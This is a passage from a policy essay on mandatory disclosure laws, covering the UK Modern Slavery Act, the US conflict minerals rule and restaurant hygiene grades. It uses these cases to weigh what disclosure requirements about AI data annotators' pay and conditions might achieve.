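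### Modern slavery statements

Britain's Modern Slavery Act is a closer comparison, because it concerns workers whom a company's customers never meet. Since 2015, large companies have had to publish an annual statement on what they do about slavery in their operations and supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation, assessed more than 16,000 statements from the first five years of reporting under the Modern Slavery Act. *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021) reports that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply and that the vast majority did not significantly improve their policies or practices. The government had not obtained any injunctions or imposed any penalties.

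*Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* (Modern Slavery PEC, 2021), by researchers at Oxford and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, separates three possible effects of the law: compliance, changes in company conduct, and a decline in slavery. The researchers found limited compliance. Companies' statements had become longer and more sophisticated, but there was no evidence that this necessarily meant more action. The researchers could not easily judge whether slavery had declined, because the statements contained too little verifiable information. Charities and campaigners had to do the monitoring without enough money or staff.

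So far, AI developers have given outsiders evidence mainly of compliance with disclosure rules, such as the number of EU summaries published. A longer entry about annotators would not by itself mean that they are paid better.

Companies that look for abuses and report them can also appear worse than companies that don't. A 2025 benchmark of 100 large companies found that only 23 had disclosed finding a case of modern slavery (IEMA, 2025). The other 77 might have had no cases, failed to look for them, or found some without disclosing them. A developer that audited its contractors and published the problems it found could likewise look worse than a rival that had never checked.

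Carle and Brewer (2023), in *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, studied more than 30,000 entries in the UK government's registry of modern slavery statements and found that statements became more robust after outreach from regulators. The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, would prescribe what statements contain and, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), allow fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Solicitors Journal points out that a company making only limited checks could still comply by describing them accurately.

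### Conflict minerals

An American rule shows that disclosure can also have harmful effects. Since 2014, companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have had to report whether these minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Congress hoped this would reduce the income of armed groups.

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by auditors who work for Congress, compared violence in the territories of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect most with violence in those it was likely to affect less. It found no reduction in violence between July 2004 and December 2022. The rule was associated with a spread of violence around informal gold mines. Armed groups had good reason to move there, because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East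 and Asia that the rule does not cover. The regulator responsible for the rule disagreed with some of the findings, and the auditors made adjustments that did not materially change them.

In 2023, an estimated 62% of the companies that went beyond a preliminary inquiry under the conflict minerals reporting rule said they could not determine where their minerals came from. But the rule encouraged companies to trace their suppliers, and the US State Department reported in 2017 that armed groups had become less active around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Peace in eastern Congo was also a very difficult goal for a reporting rule to achieve, because armed groups have many other sources of money.

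A developer could react to an annotation mandate by moving work to places where it is harder to trace. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper on broader disclosure rules, associates such rules with more new suppliers from countries with weaker enforcement. A developer could also replace people with AI judges, or buy finished datasets whose makers it never has to describe. The annotators would then lose their jobs, as some Congolese miners apparently did after the minerals rule.

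An appeals court also weakened the minerals rule by holding that making companies state that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated the First Amendment. An annotator's wage is a plainer fact, so a mandate to disclose only such figures would probably be easier to defend than one requiring developers to call their own data unethical.

### When disclosure works

Ho and colleagues explain that Fung, Graham and Weil, who wrote an influential book on disclosure policy, treated the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as a model because they were simple and reached diners as they chose where to eat. Fung, Graham and Weil's more general condition is that both the people who read the information and the organisations that disclose it use it in their everyday decisions. Restaurant owners could act on the grades because they could see customers leave and knew how to clean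 a kitchen.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these conditions are rare and have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people face too many disclosures to read, often cannot interpret the ones they do read, and would often rather not make the decision at all. Lawmakers still like these mandates because they appear to solve a problem at little cost. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once accepted the restaurant grades as a success, though they later expressed doubts about the health figures.

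Their argument is strong against a mandate aimed at ordinary users but weaker against disclosures that specialists read as part of their work. A tenant asking a chatbot about unpaid rent will not look up what an annotator earned, and would struggle to use that figure to choose between chatbots. A union researcher or a purchasing officer can compare 20 suppliers and has a reason to do so.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* examines a Californian law that makes companies disclose how they check their suppliers for human rights abuses. It finds that companies subject to the law increased their checks and that their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger when companies faced more pressure from campaigners and socially conscious shareholders. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency* describes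 what appears to be the same study, covering 1,500 companies from 2005 to 2016. The result is evidence against the claim that supply-chain disclosure always fails, but the same law may do little where companies face no such pressure.

Disclosure has put uneven pressure on developers over the treatment of annotators. Developers gave the Transparency Index new information in 2024, but scores fell the following year. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed 13 organisations, found that developers had published research on how AI may affect jobs, but none on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing in their own field. It also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour sharing information in private. This could help a regulator with powers over working conditions, but it would leave unions and customers with less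 information to use.
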